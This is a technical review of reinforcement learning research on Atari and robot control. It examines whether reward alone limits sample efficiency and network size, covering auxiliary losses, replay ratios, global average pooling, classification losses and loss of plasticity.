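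The argument also applies to agents with auxiliary losses. In 2019, Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides introduced data-efficient Rainbow, which makes one update per step, four times as many as the original Rainbow. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that this agent, and later a retuned DrQ, outperformed existing methods without any new algorithm. CURL uses data-efficient Rainbow as the base of its Atari agent. Much of the gap between CURL and the original Rainbow therefore does not come from matching crops.

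SPR's auxiliary loss also looks far less valuable beside a well-tuned baseline than beside a poorly tuned one. SPR's IQM is 0.43, far above the 0.183 of data-efficient Rainbow but only modestly above the 0.35 of the enhanced Rainbow that Liu and colleagues tested. Better use of reward alone therefore achieves about two thirds of SPR's gain over data-efficient Rainbow, though this fraction is approximate because the figures come from different papers.

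Reusing stored experience more heavily also has limits. Chen and colleagues trained their own agent on four games with one, two, four and eight updates per step. Each increase raised the score in Bank Heist, but in Breakout the score peaked at a low number of updates and then fell. In Alien and Amidar, four updates per step scored higher than one or two.

### Predicting the next screen and its events

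Liu and colleagues' agent, NASDAQ (June 2026), offers a cleaner comparison, because they switched its auxiliary losses on and off while leaving the algorithm otherwise the same. The agent has a separate policy network, but the policy's loss does not reach the encoder. The encoder learns from a value loss, much as in a DQN, and from two optional tasks. One is to predict the pixels of the next screen after a given action. The other is to predict the sum of rewards over the next few steps. Liu and colleagues tested three versions on Atari 100k:

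| Training signals | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value loss only | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Value loss and next screen | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Value loss, next screen and short-term rewards | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

Predicting the next screen raised the interquartile mean (IQM) by more than half, with no extra play. The median did not change, so the gains came mainly in games where the agent already scored relatively well. The second task doubled the median, even though its targets come entirely from reward. Liu and colleagues explain that these targets vary less than ordinary value targets because they contain only rewards the agent received, with no estimate of later rewards. An encoder can therefore learn more from the same rewards when its targets vary less.

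Two differences may explain why predicting pixels helped NASDAQ even though autoencoders did poorly. NASDAQ has to predict a later screen from an earlier one and an action, so it must represent how things move, and its value loss trains the encoder at the same time. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which predicting observations worked better than predicting features when rewards were sparse, but worse when the images contained distractions.

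Peng and colleagues (January 2026) try to focus pixel prediction on the parts of the screen that matter. Their program keeps a statistical model of the brightness values that each pixel usually takes. When a new value fits the model poorly, the program records an event at that pixel. The agent learns to predict both these events and the next screen, and errors on pixels without events count for less. A moving ball causes events, but a still background of any size causes none. When too many pixels change at once, as when a new level begins, the program ignores the loss from predicting events for that step.

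Adding this method to two agents that learn a model of the game raised the IQM of DreamerV3 from 0.521 to 0.593 and that of Simulus, a 2025 agent, from 0.913 to 1.004. In Breakout, where losing track of the ball can mean losing a life, Simulus improved from 153 points to 237 and DreamerV3 from 27 to 72. But Simulus did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, and DreamerV3 fell from 9.5 points to zero in Freeway.

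Removing the event predictor from either agent lowered its mean score over six games by about 0.4. Breakout, one of the six, could account for all of this loss. The human reference in that game is only about 29 points above random play, so a drop of 70 points there would lower the six-game mean by 0.4. The rise in the IQM over all 26 games is better evidence of a general benefit.

### Matching BBF with reward alone

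Chen and colleagues (August 2026) instead tried to make ordinary value learning more stable, without adding an auxiliary loss. Their agent consists of 16 networks with residual encoders, each trained by Q-learning to predict the distribution of future rewards, and it acts on their average. Chen and colleagues also identify a fault in DQN's targets that would explain some of its instability.

Suppose the agent fires and scores a point. The update raises the value of firing on that screen. The next screen looks almost the same, so the value of firing rises there too. The next time the network computes a target for this transition, it is likely to pick firing as the best next action, which raises the target again. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this loop could in the extreme case drive the estimate up to $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, even if firing again would earn nothing. Chen and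 colleagues found that in Alien, the best next action in the targets matched the action just taken unusually often.

To break the loop, the agent does not let the target use the same action again after a positive reward. Each network also evaluates a next action chosen by a different network, much as in Double DQN. If the largest weights in a layer grow out of proportion to the rest, the program resets that layer.

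All of this agent's training signals come from reward, and its IQM of 1.070 is the highest of the agents compared here, though the lead over BBF's 1.045 is too small to count as a real difference. It beats the human reference in 14 of the 26 games, compared with 12 for BBF. BBF has a much higher mean score, 2.247 to 1.799, mainly because it scores far more in a few games such as Demon Attack and Breakout.

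A reward-free signal improves BBF, but Chen and colleagues' agent can reach the same level on two hours of play without one. Reward alone therefore supplies enough information for human-level play on the middle half of these games, provided that the agent uses it carefully. Their agent needs more updates than BBF, however. At four updates per step, it makes about 400,000 updates to each of 16 networks, or 6.4 million in total, while BBF makes 800,000 updates to one network.

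The number of networks probably mattered most. In tests on four games, increasing it from 2 to 16 usually improved the score, whereas the layer resets and the rule about repeated actions clearly helped only in Alien. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* does not include a version with the SPR loss, so a reward-free signal might still raise the score further.

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026) averages the value estimates of five BBF networks, each with its own SPR loss and replay memory. At two updates per step, the ensemble had an IQM of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for a single BBF network. It scored higher than the single network in 15 of the 26 games and took about eight times as much computing time.

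### Dividing the credit

Comparisons that change one factor and hold the auxiliary signal or the number of updates fixed give the best estimate of what each contributes:

| Comparison | What changed | IQM |
|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ with and without next-screen prediction | Reward-free signal | 0.23 to 0.36 |
| Simulus with and without events | Reward-free signal and weighting of pixels | 0.913 to 1.004 |
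| BBF at two and eight updates per step | Reuse of data | 0.84 to 1.045 |
| SR-SPR and BBF at equal replay ratios | Network, resets and target settings | Up by about 0.45 |
| One BBF network and five | Averaging of value estimates | 0.84 to 0.96 |

The two scores for BBF at different replay ratios come from different research teams, so that row is less reliable than the others. The first two rows, together with the drop in BBF's score without the SPR loss, are solid evidence that richer signals improve learning from a fixed amount of play. The relative improvement is largest for NASDAQ, the weakest of these agents.

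Reusing data more heavily accounts for much of the early progress on Atari 100k, including most or all of SimPLe's advantage over Rainbow, and for part of later agents' lead over DQN. The largest improvement in the table, from SR-SPR to BBF, came from a better network and a training procedure that kept the network able to learn. Both agents used the same auxiliary loss and the same number of updates.

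The strongest agents with and without a reward-free signal also fail in the same games. In Private Eye, where reward is hard to find, BBF scores 41 points and Chen and colleagues' agent scores 100, while the human reference score is 69,571. In Seaquest, both reach less than 3% of the human level.

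## Experiments on network size

Larger networks usually perform better in image recognition and language modelling, but adding filters, units or layers to a network that predicts values more often lowers its score than raises it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, give this as the reason tiny three-layer convolutional networks from DQN's early days are still common. SR-SPR's performance collapsed in wider networks, but its successor BBF gained from an encoder four times the usual width.

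LeCun's explanation is that a value network has too little to predict. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz et al., 2025) expresses the same idea as a ratio of feedback to parameters. For a DQN that scores on one step in 100, the full training run supplies at most 2.4 bits per parameter. If every layer were four times as wide, the network would have about 27 million parameters and this maximum would fall to 0.15 bits per parameter.

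Alternatively, the layers or the loss may make large networks hard to train, however informative the reward is. Experiments can separate the two explanations. If the reward contains too little information, adding prediction targets should make a large network useful, but repairing the layers or the loss should not. The simplest effect of too little information would be for the score to level off as the network grows. The score falls instead, so something else must be going wrong, such as overfitting or unstable training.

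### One connection causes most of the loss

In *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar and Castro (2025) looked for the part of the network responsible. They trained Rainbow on 20 Atari games for 200 million frames, with five runs per setting. They replaced DQN's three convolutional layers with a deeper residual encoder that generally scores higher, taken from an agent called IMPALA.

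Making every layer four times as wide lowered the score. Widening only the first dense layer, until the network had as many parameters as the fully enlarged one, lowered the score by almost the same amount. Most of the drop therefore came from the connection between the encoder and the dense layer.

This connection is large because the program flattens the encoder's output into one long list and connects every number in it to every dense unit. If the output has height $H$, width $W$ and $C$ channels, and the dense layer has $D$ units, the connection has

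$$H \times W \times C \times D$$

weights. Making the whole network four times as wide multiplies both $C$ and $D$ by four, and the connection by 16. In a DQN it would grow from 1.6 million weights to 25.7 million, about 96% of the network.

Flattening also loses the encoder's weight sharing across the screen. A dense unit has separate weights for each position, so it has to relearn what a missile means in each cell.

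In another test, Sokar and Castro kept the widened dense layer and added residual blocks to the encoder. The score rose sharply, although the network was even larger and the reward was the same. They think the dense layer could make better use of the more abstract features from a deeper encoder.

### Average pooling

Their remedy is global average pooling, a standard component of image classifiers. It replaces each channel's map of activity, $F_{ijc}$, with the average over all positions:

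$$g_c = \frac{1}{H W}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} F_{ijc}$$

The connection then needs only $C \times D$ weights. For DQN's own encoder, whose output is 7 × 7 × 64, the numbers are:

| Units in the dense layer | Flattened | Flattened, 90% of weights removed | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (standard) | 1.61 million | 0.16 million | 0.03 million |
| 1,024 | 3.21 million | 0.32 million | 0.07 million |
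| 2,048 | 6.42 million | 0.64 million | 0.13 million |
| 4,096 | 12.85 million | 1.28 million | 0.26 million |

Pooling significantly improved Rainbow's score at every width tested, up to eight times the standard width. Pooling also helped on the full set of 60 games, at higher replay ratios, with DQN's original encoder, and in data-efficient Rainbow on Atari 100k. Taking the maximum over positions worked less well than taking the average.

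An agent can play Pong even after pooling averages away the positions of objects, perhaps because the convolutional layers can relate objects to one another before the averaging. Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, calculate that each cell in the IMPALA encoder's output can draw on a region 141 pixels wide, wider than the whole 84-pixel screen. Each cell in DQN's encoder covers a region only 36 pixels wide, so this explanation is weaker for DQN, but pooling still helped.

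These experiments are limited evidence against the idea that reward makes wide networks fail. The reward was the same in all of them, but LeCun's argument is about how much a network has to learn, and pooling widens the dense layer while leaving fewer weights to train from reward. A pooled network with 4,096 dense units has about a sixth as many weights between its convolutional and dense layers as an ordinary DQN.

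Sokar and Castro's test of depth partly answers this objection. They added another dense layer after the first, which contributes 4.2 million weights if both layers have 2,048 units. Without pooling, the extra layer lowered the score, and widening the layers as well lowered it further. With pooling, the deeper and wider network still performed well. Reward could therefore train millions of additional weights once the connection to the encoder was small.

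### Experts, tokens and pruning

Researchers had already found several ways to make larger value networks work, and Sokar and Castro argue that these succeed because they change the same connection. In 2024, Obando Ceron and colleagues replaced the dense layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks whose outputs the program combines with learned weights. They treated each position in the encoder's output as a separate token, a list of $C$ numbers, instead of flattening the output. The experts apply the same weights to every token, so the connection shrinks to $C \times D$ weights, as it does with pooling.

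Sokar and several co-authors later showed that a single expert did almost as well as many, so most of the gain came from splitting the output into tokens and little from the experts themselves.

Pruning keeps the flattened connection but removes most of its weights. Sokar and Castro start with the full network and gradually delete the smallest weights between 8 million and 160 million frames, until 10% remain. Earlier work had pruned the encoder and dense layers together. Sokar and Castro got better results when they pruned only the widened connection and left the encoder intact. They also got better results by limiting sparsity to that connection in two methods that start with a sparse network, one with fixed connections and one that periodically moves them.

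After 100 million frames, pooling scored highest of all these methods. It also beat weight decay and layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within a layer to a standard range. Pooling was also the fastest, because the program simulates sparse layers by multiplying the deleted weights by zero, which saves no computation. Two other teams proposed similar pooling at about the same time, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one team's settings.

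### Classification instead of regression

Other work replaces DQN's squared error with a classification loss without changing the layers. The network predicts a probability for each of several bins of possible values, as in Rainbow, and trains on cross-entropy, the usual loss for image classifiers.

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) reports that this change significantly improved performance and the benefit from larger networks in a variety of domains. The new loss adds no information about the game, because the targets still come from the same rewards and estimates of future reward. The paper attributes most of the gain to better handling of noisy targets and of targets that shift during training.

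The gradients suggest why. With a squared error, the gradient on the prediction grows in proportion to the error, so a single bad target can cause a large update unless the program clips it. With cross-entropy, the gradient on the network's raw output for bin $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \hat p_i - p_i$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted probability and $p_i$ the target probability. This always lies between −1 and 1.

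A classification loss is not sufficient by itself, because Rainbow already uses one and its score still fell when Sokar and Castro widened it.

### Larger images

The connection also grows with the image. The first DQN used an 84 × 84 input partly because the graphics software of the time required square images. To test whether agents could use more detail, Trumpp and colleagues modified Procgen, a set of 16 games with automatically generated levels, to draw the same scene at resolutions from 48 × 48 to 112 × 112 pixels. They trained PPO agents from reward alone, with five runs per game.

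When the encoder's output is flattened, the number of weights connecting it to the dense layer grows with the square of the resolution. For an IMPALA encoder four times the standard width, followed by 256 dense units, there are 2.1 million of these weights at 64 × 64 pixels and 6.4 million at 112 × 112. With pooling, there are about 33,000 at either resolution.

On levels outside its training set, the flattened network's normalised score peaked at 0.527 at 80 × 80 pixels and then declined. The pooled network kept improving and reached 0.674 at 112 × 112, 28% above the flattened network's peak. The gains were largest in games such as Dodgeball and Starpilot, where the agent must track small moving objects. They were small in CoinRun, which has large static obstacles.

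Reward-trained encoders can therefore use higher-resolution images, at least in Procgen. Some of Atari agents' trouble with small objects may come from their low-resolution input, but Trumpp and colleagues did not test Atari or DQN. Higher resolution also helped the flattened network on harder levels, and when an extra stage of convolutions shrank its output. Training took about 2.7 times as long at 112 × 112 pixels as at 64 × 64.

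### More predictions for wider networks

If a shortage of targets limits useful size, larger networks should benefit from more of them. Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Proto-Value Networks*, tested this on Atari by giving the encoder a varying number of invented tasks:

1. For each task, the program creates a small network with random weights and sets a threshold so that a chosen share of all screens exceeds it.
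2. It assigns an invented reward $r_i(x)$ of 1 to screens above the threshold and 0 to the rest.
3. The main network learns to predict, for every action, the discounted sum of these rewards if all later actions are random.

The training target for task $i$ is

$$y_i = r_i(x) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'} \hat\psi_i(x',a')$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\hat\psi_i$ the network's own prediction for the next screen $x'$. It resembles a DQN's target, with an invented reward in place of the score and an average over actions in place of the maximum.

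Farebrother and colleagues trained IMPALA encoders on stored DQN play without using the game score. They then froze each encoder and trained only a linear output layer on the real reward for one million agent steps. They compared four widths and up to 100 tasks on five games, with 45 runs per combination.

Wider encoders did better even with few tasks, and they could also benefit from more tasks. The best number of tasks was 10 at twice the standard width and between 50 and 100 at eight times the standard width. LeCun's argument predicts this pattern. On 46 games, the widest encoder with 100 tasks beat encoders trained with SPR, with random cumulants or by imitating the recorded actions. After 3.75 million steps of rewarded play, a linear agent using this encoder was competitive in many games with a DQN trained for 50 million steps.

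But the amount of information in the targets cannot fully explain the results. When Farebrother and colleagues replaced the random networks with hash functions, which can put two nearly identical screens in different sets, the agents did much worse. A hash function can supply as many bits per screen as a random network, but those bits contain little information about which screens are alike. The agents also did much worse when the target used the maximum over actions, as a DQN's does. The invented rewards were the same, so the likely cause is less stable learning.

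Farebrother and colleagues were surprised that a network with tens of millions of parameters could use so few tasks. The experiment also doesn't include encoders of the same widths trained on the game's own reward, which would be the most relevant comparison here.

### Very deep networks without reward

The largest gains from size come from a method that does not use reward. Wang and colleagues used contrastive reinforcement learning to train simulated robots to reach commanded goals, such as a position in a maze. The critic has two encoders, one for the current state and action and one for a goal. For each state and action in a batch, the matching goal is a state that the robot reached later in the same attempt, and the critic is trained to distinguish it from the goals of other attempts. The policy then learns to choose actions that the critic associates with the commanded goal.

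With batches of 512, as in Augmented Temporal Contrast, a correct match carries up to 9 bits of information. The robot gets this feedback even when it misses the commanded goal, because every attempt reaches some state.

Most networks for such tasks have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues increased the depth from four to 64. The scores are the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent near its goal:

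| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pushing an object, easy version | 308 | 762 | 2.5 |
| Four-legged robot, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 | 52 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 |

Most gains were between twofold and fiftyfold. Scores often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. A humanoid controlled by a four-layer network threw itself towards the target, while one controlled by a 16-layer network walked. In the U-shaped maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers.

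Wang and colleagues also added layers to the networks of three agents that learn from temporal-difference targets. One agent used SAC, a standard actor-critic algorithm for robot control. The other two added hindsight experience replay to SAC and to TD3, a similar algorithm. This technique relabels a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the robot ended up. None of the agents improved beyond four layers, and some got worse.

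These results seem to fit LeCun's explanation, though temporal-difference learning may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of reward. Hindsight replay gives an agent frequent rewards, and the agents that used it didn't benefit from depth either. Removing reward also doesn't guarantee gains from depth. Two methods that imitate the robot's own successful attempts mostly failed to improve, and the contrastive method usually got worse with depth when it learned from a fixed set of recorded data.

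Removing the residual connections, the layer normalisation or the smooth alternative to the rectifier made the deep networks perform worse. The ratios can exaggerate the benefit of depth where the shallow network barely worked. In two humanoid mazes, the 64-layer contrastive agent did not outperform ordinary SAC, which trained a far smaller network on reward.

Part of the gain came from better exploration. To measure this, Wang and colleagues had a third network collect data, then trained a deep and a shallow network on that same data. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did poorly when the collector was shallow. A larger network can thus make better use of good data, but it cannot make up for necessary experience that the data lack.

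These robots receive their joint positions and similar quantities as numbers, so their networks have no convolutional encoder or flattened image. The experiments are not direct evidence about Atari, but they show that learning by trial and error does not generally require small networks.

A 2026 method supports the idea that the form of the loss matters. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, borrow from the statistics of survival times. Their critic predicts $h(t)$, the probability that the robot reaches the goal at step $t$ if it has not done so before. The probability that it is still on its way after step $t$ is then

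$$S(t) = \prod_{j=0}^{t}\big(1-h(j)\big)$$

and the critic prefers actions that make this fall quickly. It trains by classifying recorded attempts according to whether and when they reached a goal.

The survival method also improved with depth. With at most 32 layers, it beat the contrastive agent, which had up to 64, in seven of 12 environments. On the easy pushing task, it came close to the best possible score with four layers, while the contrastive agent needed 16, so a better loss can sometimes substitute for a deeper network. On the hard pushing task, it failed because the arm rarely touched the object by chance.

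### Two training signals in one agent

In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) compared training signals within a single agent. Its encoder learns to predict the next state, the reward and the end of the episode, while its critic learns from temporal-difference targets. They enlarged one part at a time, by up to five times in both width and depth, on two difficult simulated-robot tasks.

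With layer normalisation and residual connections, the encoder kept improving at the largest size, but the critic deteriorated even with both. This comparison is closer than one between separate algorithms, and it favours richer prediction targets. However, the encoder and critic do different jobs. A critic behind a good encoder may have little left to learn and so little use for extra capacity, which could explain a plateau but not a decline.

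Both results depended on the architecture. Without layer normalisation, the encoder failed to learn even at its normal size, despite its richer targets. The critic could grow successfully when the program removed 60% of its weights and periodically rearranged the remaining connections, even though it still trained on the temporal-difference target.

### Large networks trained on reward

Kumar and colleagues trained a single network to play 40 Atari games. It learned offline, meaning only from stored DQN play. Their main data set contained the first fifth of DQN's training on each game, 400 million transitions in total. The play in this data set had an interquartile mean score of 51% of the human reference.

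Earlier work by Lee and colleagues had found that this kind of offline Q-learning did not improve with larger IMPALA encoders and sometimes got worse. Kumar and colleagues used ResNets instead, a family of deep residual networks from image recognition, and changed how the encoder's output reaches the dense layers. Scores now rose with size. They rose with both kinds of loss, but much more with classification:

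| Loss | ResNet-50, median score | ResNet-101, median score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 41.1% | 59.5% |
| Classification | 53.5% | 98.9% |

The best network had an interquartile mean (IQM) score of 77.8%, well above that of the play it learned from. The largest networks had about 80 million parameters, nearly 50 times as many as a DQN. Kumar and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to the IMPALA encoder, noting that it had also scaled badly in a method based on supervised learning. Sokar and Castro's later findings agree. Each main result comes from a single training run because training the networks took so much compute.

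This looks like a clear counterexample to the claim that reward cannot train large networks, but the network learned from more than reward. To avoid overestimating actions missing from the data, the loss includes the term

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\Big)$$

where $a$ is the action that DQN took and $\alpha$ is 0.05. Mathematically, this is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that predicts DQN's action from the action values. With 18 actions, each recorded action can carry up to 4.2 bits, far more than a sparse reward. Kumar and colleagues found that the term was crucial for good average performance. Forty games also give the shared encoder 40 value functions to support, which is itself a way of giving it more to predict.

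Even so, the features transferred well. When Kumar and colleagues adapted the encoder to five new games with 1% of a DQN's usual data, it did better than encoders trained by contrastive matching or by filling in hidden parts of the screen. Training on the score of many games may produce more useful features than a self-supervised loss that ignores the score. But none of the pretrained encoders helped much when an agent had to learn an entirely new game through its own play.

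Transformers, the networks behind large language models, provide a cleaner test of learning from reward. *TQL* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers to predict values on 25 robot tasks from fixed data sets, using ordinary temporal-difference learning with a squared error. On one group of tasks, enlarging the network from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters cut the success rate from 46% to 6%.

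A transformer decides how much weight to give each part of its input through attention. In the large networks, almost all the attention went to a few inputs. Dong and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which is low when a few inputs dominate:

$$H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$$

They added a loss that keeps this entropy near a chosen level in every layer, and a marker that distinguishes states from actions. The largest network then performed 43% better than the smallest, averaged over all tasks. With earlier methods, the largest network performed about 11% worse on average than the smallest over the same range of sizes.

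Training used the same fixed data and the same reward with and without the new entropy loss, so better exploration cannot explain the result. The entropy loss also contains no information about the task. The policy was trained partly to imitate recorded actions, but the value network was not. On these tasks, at least, reward could train a value network of 26 million parameters, which had looked impossible because of a fault in the architecture.

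### How far reward limits useful size

Atari scores fall when a value network grows, but reward is not the cause. Keeping the reward the same, Sokar and Castro reproduced most of the fall by widening one connection and reversed it by pooling. Dong and colleagues reversed a similar fall in transformers without adding any information about the task.

A weaker version of LeCun's claim remains plausible: once a network's architecture works, the training signal determines how much the network gains from being larger. The proto-value networks support this on Atari, and the contrastive and survival methods support it for robots. But the methods that scaled best also avoided the usual temporal-difference targets for reward, which shift during training and depend on a maximum over uncertain estimates. These methods provided both more information and steadier targets, so the experiments do not show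 which one made larger networks worthwhile.

One way to test whether the reward limits how much of a network is useful would be to train the same pooled network on Atari at several widths, once on reward alone and once with an auxiliary loss such as SPR's. If the performance gap between the two grew with width, the reward would be the limit. If the gap stayed constant, the auxiliary loss would help small and large networks equally. Sokar and Castro leave open whether combining pooling with methods for learning better features would help more than either alone.

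## Measurements inside the network

A network can contain millions of weights and use only a small part of them. Scores don't show this, so researchers have measured the activity inside trained agents. They found that value networks tend to become less able to learn as training goes on, which they call loss of plasticity. If this happens because reward provides too little information, the loss should be worst in games where points are rare, and training the network to predict something else as well should reduce it. If value learning causes the loss, it should also appear where rewards are frequent and lessen once the training targets stop changing.

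### Rank, dormant units and random targets

Effective rank describes how varied a network's features are. Suppose a DQN processes several thousand screens, and its last hidden layer outputs 512 numbers for each. These numbers form a table $\Phi$ with one row per screen. Its singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, measure how strongly the rows extend along independent directions. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count the directions needed to reach 99% of the total:

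$$\text{srank}(\Phi)=\min\Big\{k:\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i}\ge 0.99\Big\}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. With four features and singular values of 8, 1.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the first two make up 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 2.

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the singular values by the square root of the number of screens and count those above 0.01. If the four values above are already scaled this way, the count is four. If every feature then shrinks to a thousandth of its size, the effective rank is still 2, but this count falls to zero. It therefore detects when all the features shrink toward zero, as the theory predicts when every reward is zero.

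Dormant units are units that hardly respond to any screen. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare each unit's average activity with the average for its layer:

$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|}$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the output of unit $i$ for screen $x$, and $H$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if $s_i$ is at or below a chosen threshold. If four units have average outputs of 2.4, 1.52, 0.08 and 0, the layer's average is 1. One unit is dormant at a threshold of 0, and two are dormant at a threshold of 0.1.

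The most direct test of plasticity is to give a copy of the network arbitrary new targets and train it for a fixed number of updates. Lyle and colleagues take their targets from a randomly initialised network and measure the error that remains. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, report the share of the error that training removes:

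$$\mathcal{P}=\frac{L_{\text{before}}-L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

Each target is the network's current prediction plus the sine of a random angle. The average squared sine is 0.5, so every test starts from an error of about 0.5. Plasticity is the fraction of that error that training removes. If training brings the error down to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. If the same test later in the run only brings it down to 0.4, plasticity has fallen to 0.2.

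### Falling rank and targets that the network makes itself

When Kumar and colleagues trained DQNs on stored Atari play, the effective rank of the networks' features fell after an initial learning period, often until only 20 to 100 of the 512 dimensions were active. Scores generally fell too, and using four times as much data did not prevent the drop in rank. In agents that gathered their own data, more updates per step made the rank fall sooner and lowered the score.

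A rank this low is still enough for one set of action values, but perhaps not for the later ones the network has to learn. In Seaquest, the gap between predictions and targets grew as the rank fell.

To find the cause, Kumar and colleagues trained networks to predict the value of a fixed policy using two kinds of target. The rank fell with temporal-difference targets, which contain the network's own estimates. It did not collapse when the target was the discounted sum of the rewards the agent later received. The game's rewards were the same in both cases, so sparse rewards alone cannot explain the fall. However, the discounted sum also passes each reward to all earlier steps at once, so the two kinds of target differ in how they spread reward information as well as in whether they contain the network's estimates.

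They argue that the rank falls because gradient descent strengthens large singular values faster than small ones. Fitting one set of targets lowers the rank slightly, the network computes the next targets from these poorer features, and the losses accumulate. For a simplified network without rectifiers, they prove that the rank falls when the new targets are close to the previous estimates. This condition is probably common when reward is sparse, because most targets are then slightly discounted older estimates for nearly the same screen. Sparse reward could therefore worsen a loss of rank that starts in value learning.

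Kumar and colleagues tried to keep the rank up with a penalty on the gap between the largest and smallest singular values, $\sigma_{\max}^2-\sigma_{\min}^2$. The results on Atari were mixed:

| Agent | Data | Median change in score |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | Stored play | +74.5% (better in 16 of 16 games) |
| CQL, a method designed for stored data | Stored play | +14.1% (better in 11 of 16 games) |
| Rainbow | Its own play | +20.6% |
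| DQN | Its own play | −11.5% |

Low rank cannot be the whole problem if raising it makes an ordinary DQN perform worse. Kumar and colleagues say that the penalty treats a symptom, not the root cause. *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (2022) found, in experiments on Atari and two other sets of tasks, that temporal-difference targets alone do not explain the collapse in rank, and that several other factors can produce a misleading link between rank and performance.

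### What happens when points are rare

The best evidence that reward alone gives the network too little to learn from comes from Lyle and colleagues, who compared Montezuma's Revenge with Pong, where points are frequent. They measured feature rank in a Double DQN, the same agent with random cumulants added, and QR-DQN, which predicts many points on the distribution of future returns. Feature rank was lower in Montezuma's Revenge, where QR-DQN's features collapsed the most. This fits the theory for zero reward, since QR-DQN's many outputs all have to predict the same zero return. Random cumulants, which had already helped in Montezuma's Revenge, also raised the feature rank there.

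The pattern is less clear across more games. In Rainbow agents, feature rank fell after the first 10 million frames in most of the 57 Atari games, including games with plenty of reward. The agents' ability to fit random targets also declined modestly in most of the games tested, whether or not reward was sparse. Capacity loss can therefore occur without sparse reward, although sparse reward seems to make it worse.

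Lyle and colleagues then tried to prevent the collapse with a regulariser called InFeR. It adds ten outputs $g_i$ to the last hidden layer and trains them to reproduce what they computed at the start of training, multiplied by 100:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InFeR}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(g_i(x;\theta)-100\,g_i(x;\theta_0)\big)^2\right]$$

where $\theta_0$ are the network's initial weights. These targets contain no information about the score or the rules of the game. Yet InFeR produced large gains in Montezuma's Revenge for both Rainbow and Double DQN. The unmodified Double DQN scored zero throughout. With InFeR, it overtook the unmodified Rainbow in the last 40 million frames, although it still explored by epsilon-greedy choice.

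This suggests that having targets other than zero mattered more than giving the network more information about the game. A control experiment supports that reading. Feeding the outputs of a random network into Rainbow's final layer did not help, so InFeR must work by changing how the earlier layers learn. Lyle and colleagues conclude that agents are limited in this game by poor representations as well as poor exploration. These causes are hard to separate, because a network whose features have collapsed gives nearly the same action the highest value on every screen. More varied features make the highest-valued action vary too, so InFeR may have improved exploration as a side effect.

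InFeR also slowed learning in some games, including Asteroids and James Bond. Doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced, removed or reversed this disadvantage, probably because the wider layer had room to keep its old features and learn new ones. Rainbow did not make consistent progress in Tennis, Solaris or Private Eye with or without InFeR, so the kind of collapse that InFeR prevents does not seem to be the obstacle in those games.

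In the games where Rainbow scored below the human reference, the agents with low feature rank all scored less than half the reference. Low rank could be a cause or a result of the poor scores, because an agent that never scores gives its network only zeros to predict. In a version of Pong without negative rewards, the features collapsed early and the agent began to score only after they recovered. This order suggests that the collapse hindered the agent, though the evidence is from a single run.

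### Too much training on early data

Heavy reuse of stored play can cause similar damage even when reward is available. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 transitions, then updated its networks 100,000 times on them. The robot had not recovered after almost a million more transitions of normal training.

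If a replay memory keeps every transition, the agent draws early ones more often because they have been available for longer. Suppose an agent plays 100,000 steps and draws 64 stored transitions at random at each step. On average, it will draw the transition from step 1,000 about 295 times and the one from step 50,000 about 44 times.

Nikishin and colleagues also checked whether an agent that fails in this way has collected useless data. They trained the robot with nine updates per step, which made it perform poorly, and gave its replay memory to a new agent with random weights. The new agent learned quickly and approached the best possible score. The stored rewards were informative enough, but the old networks could no longer learn from them.

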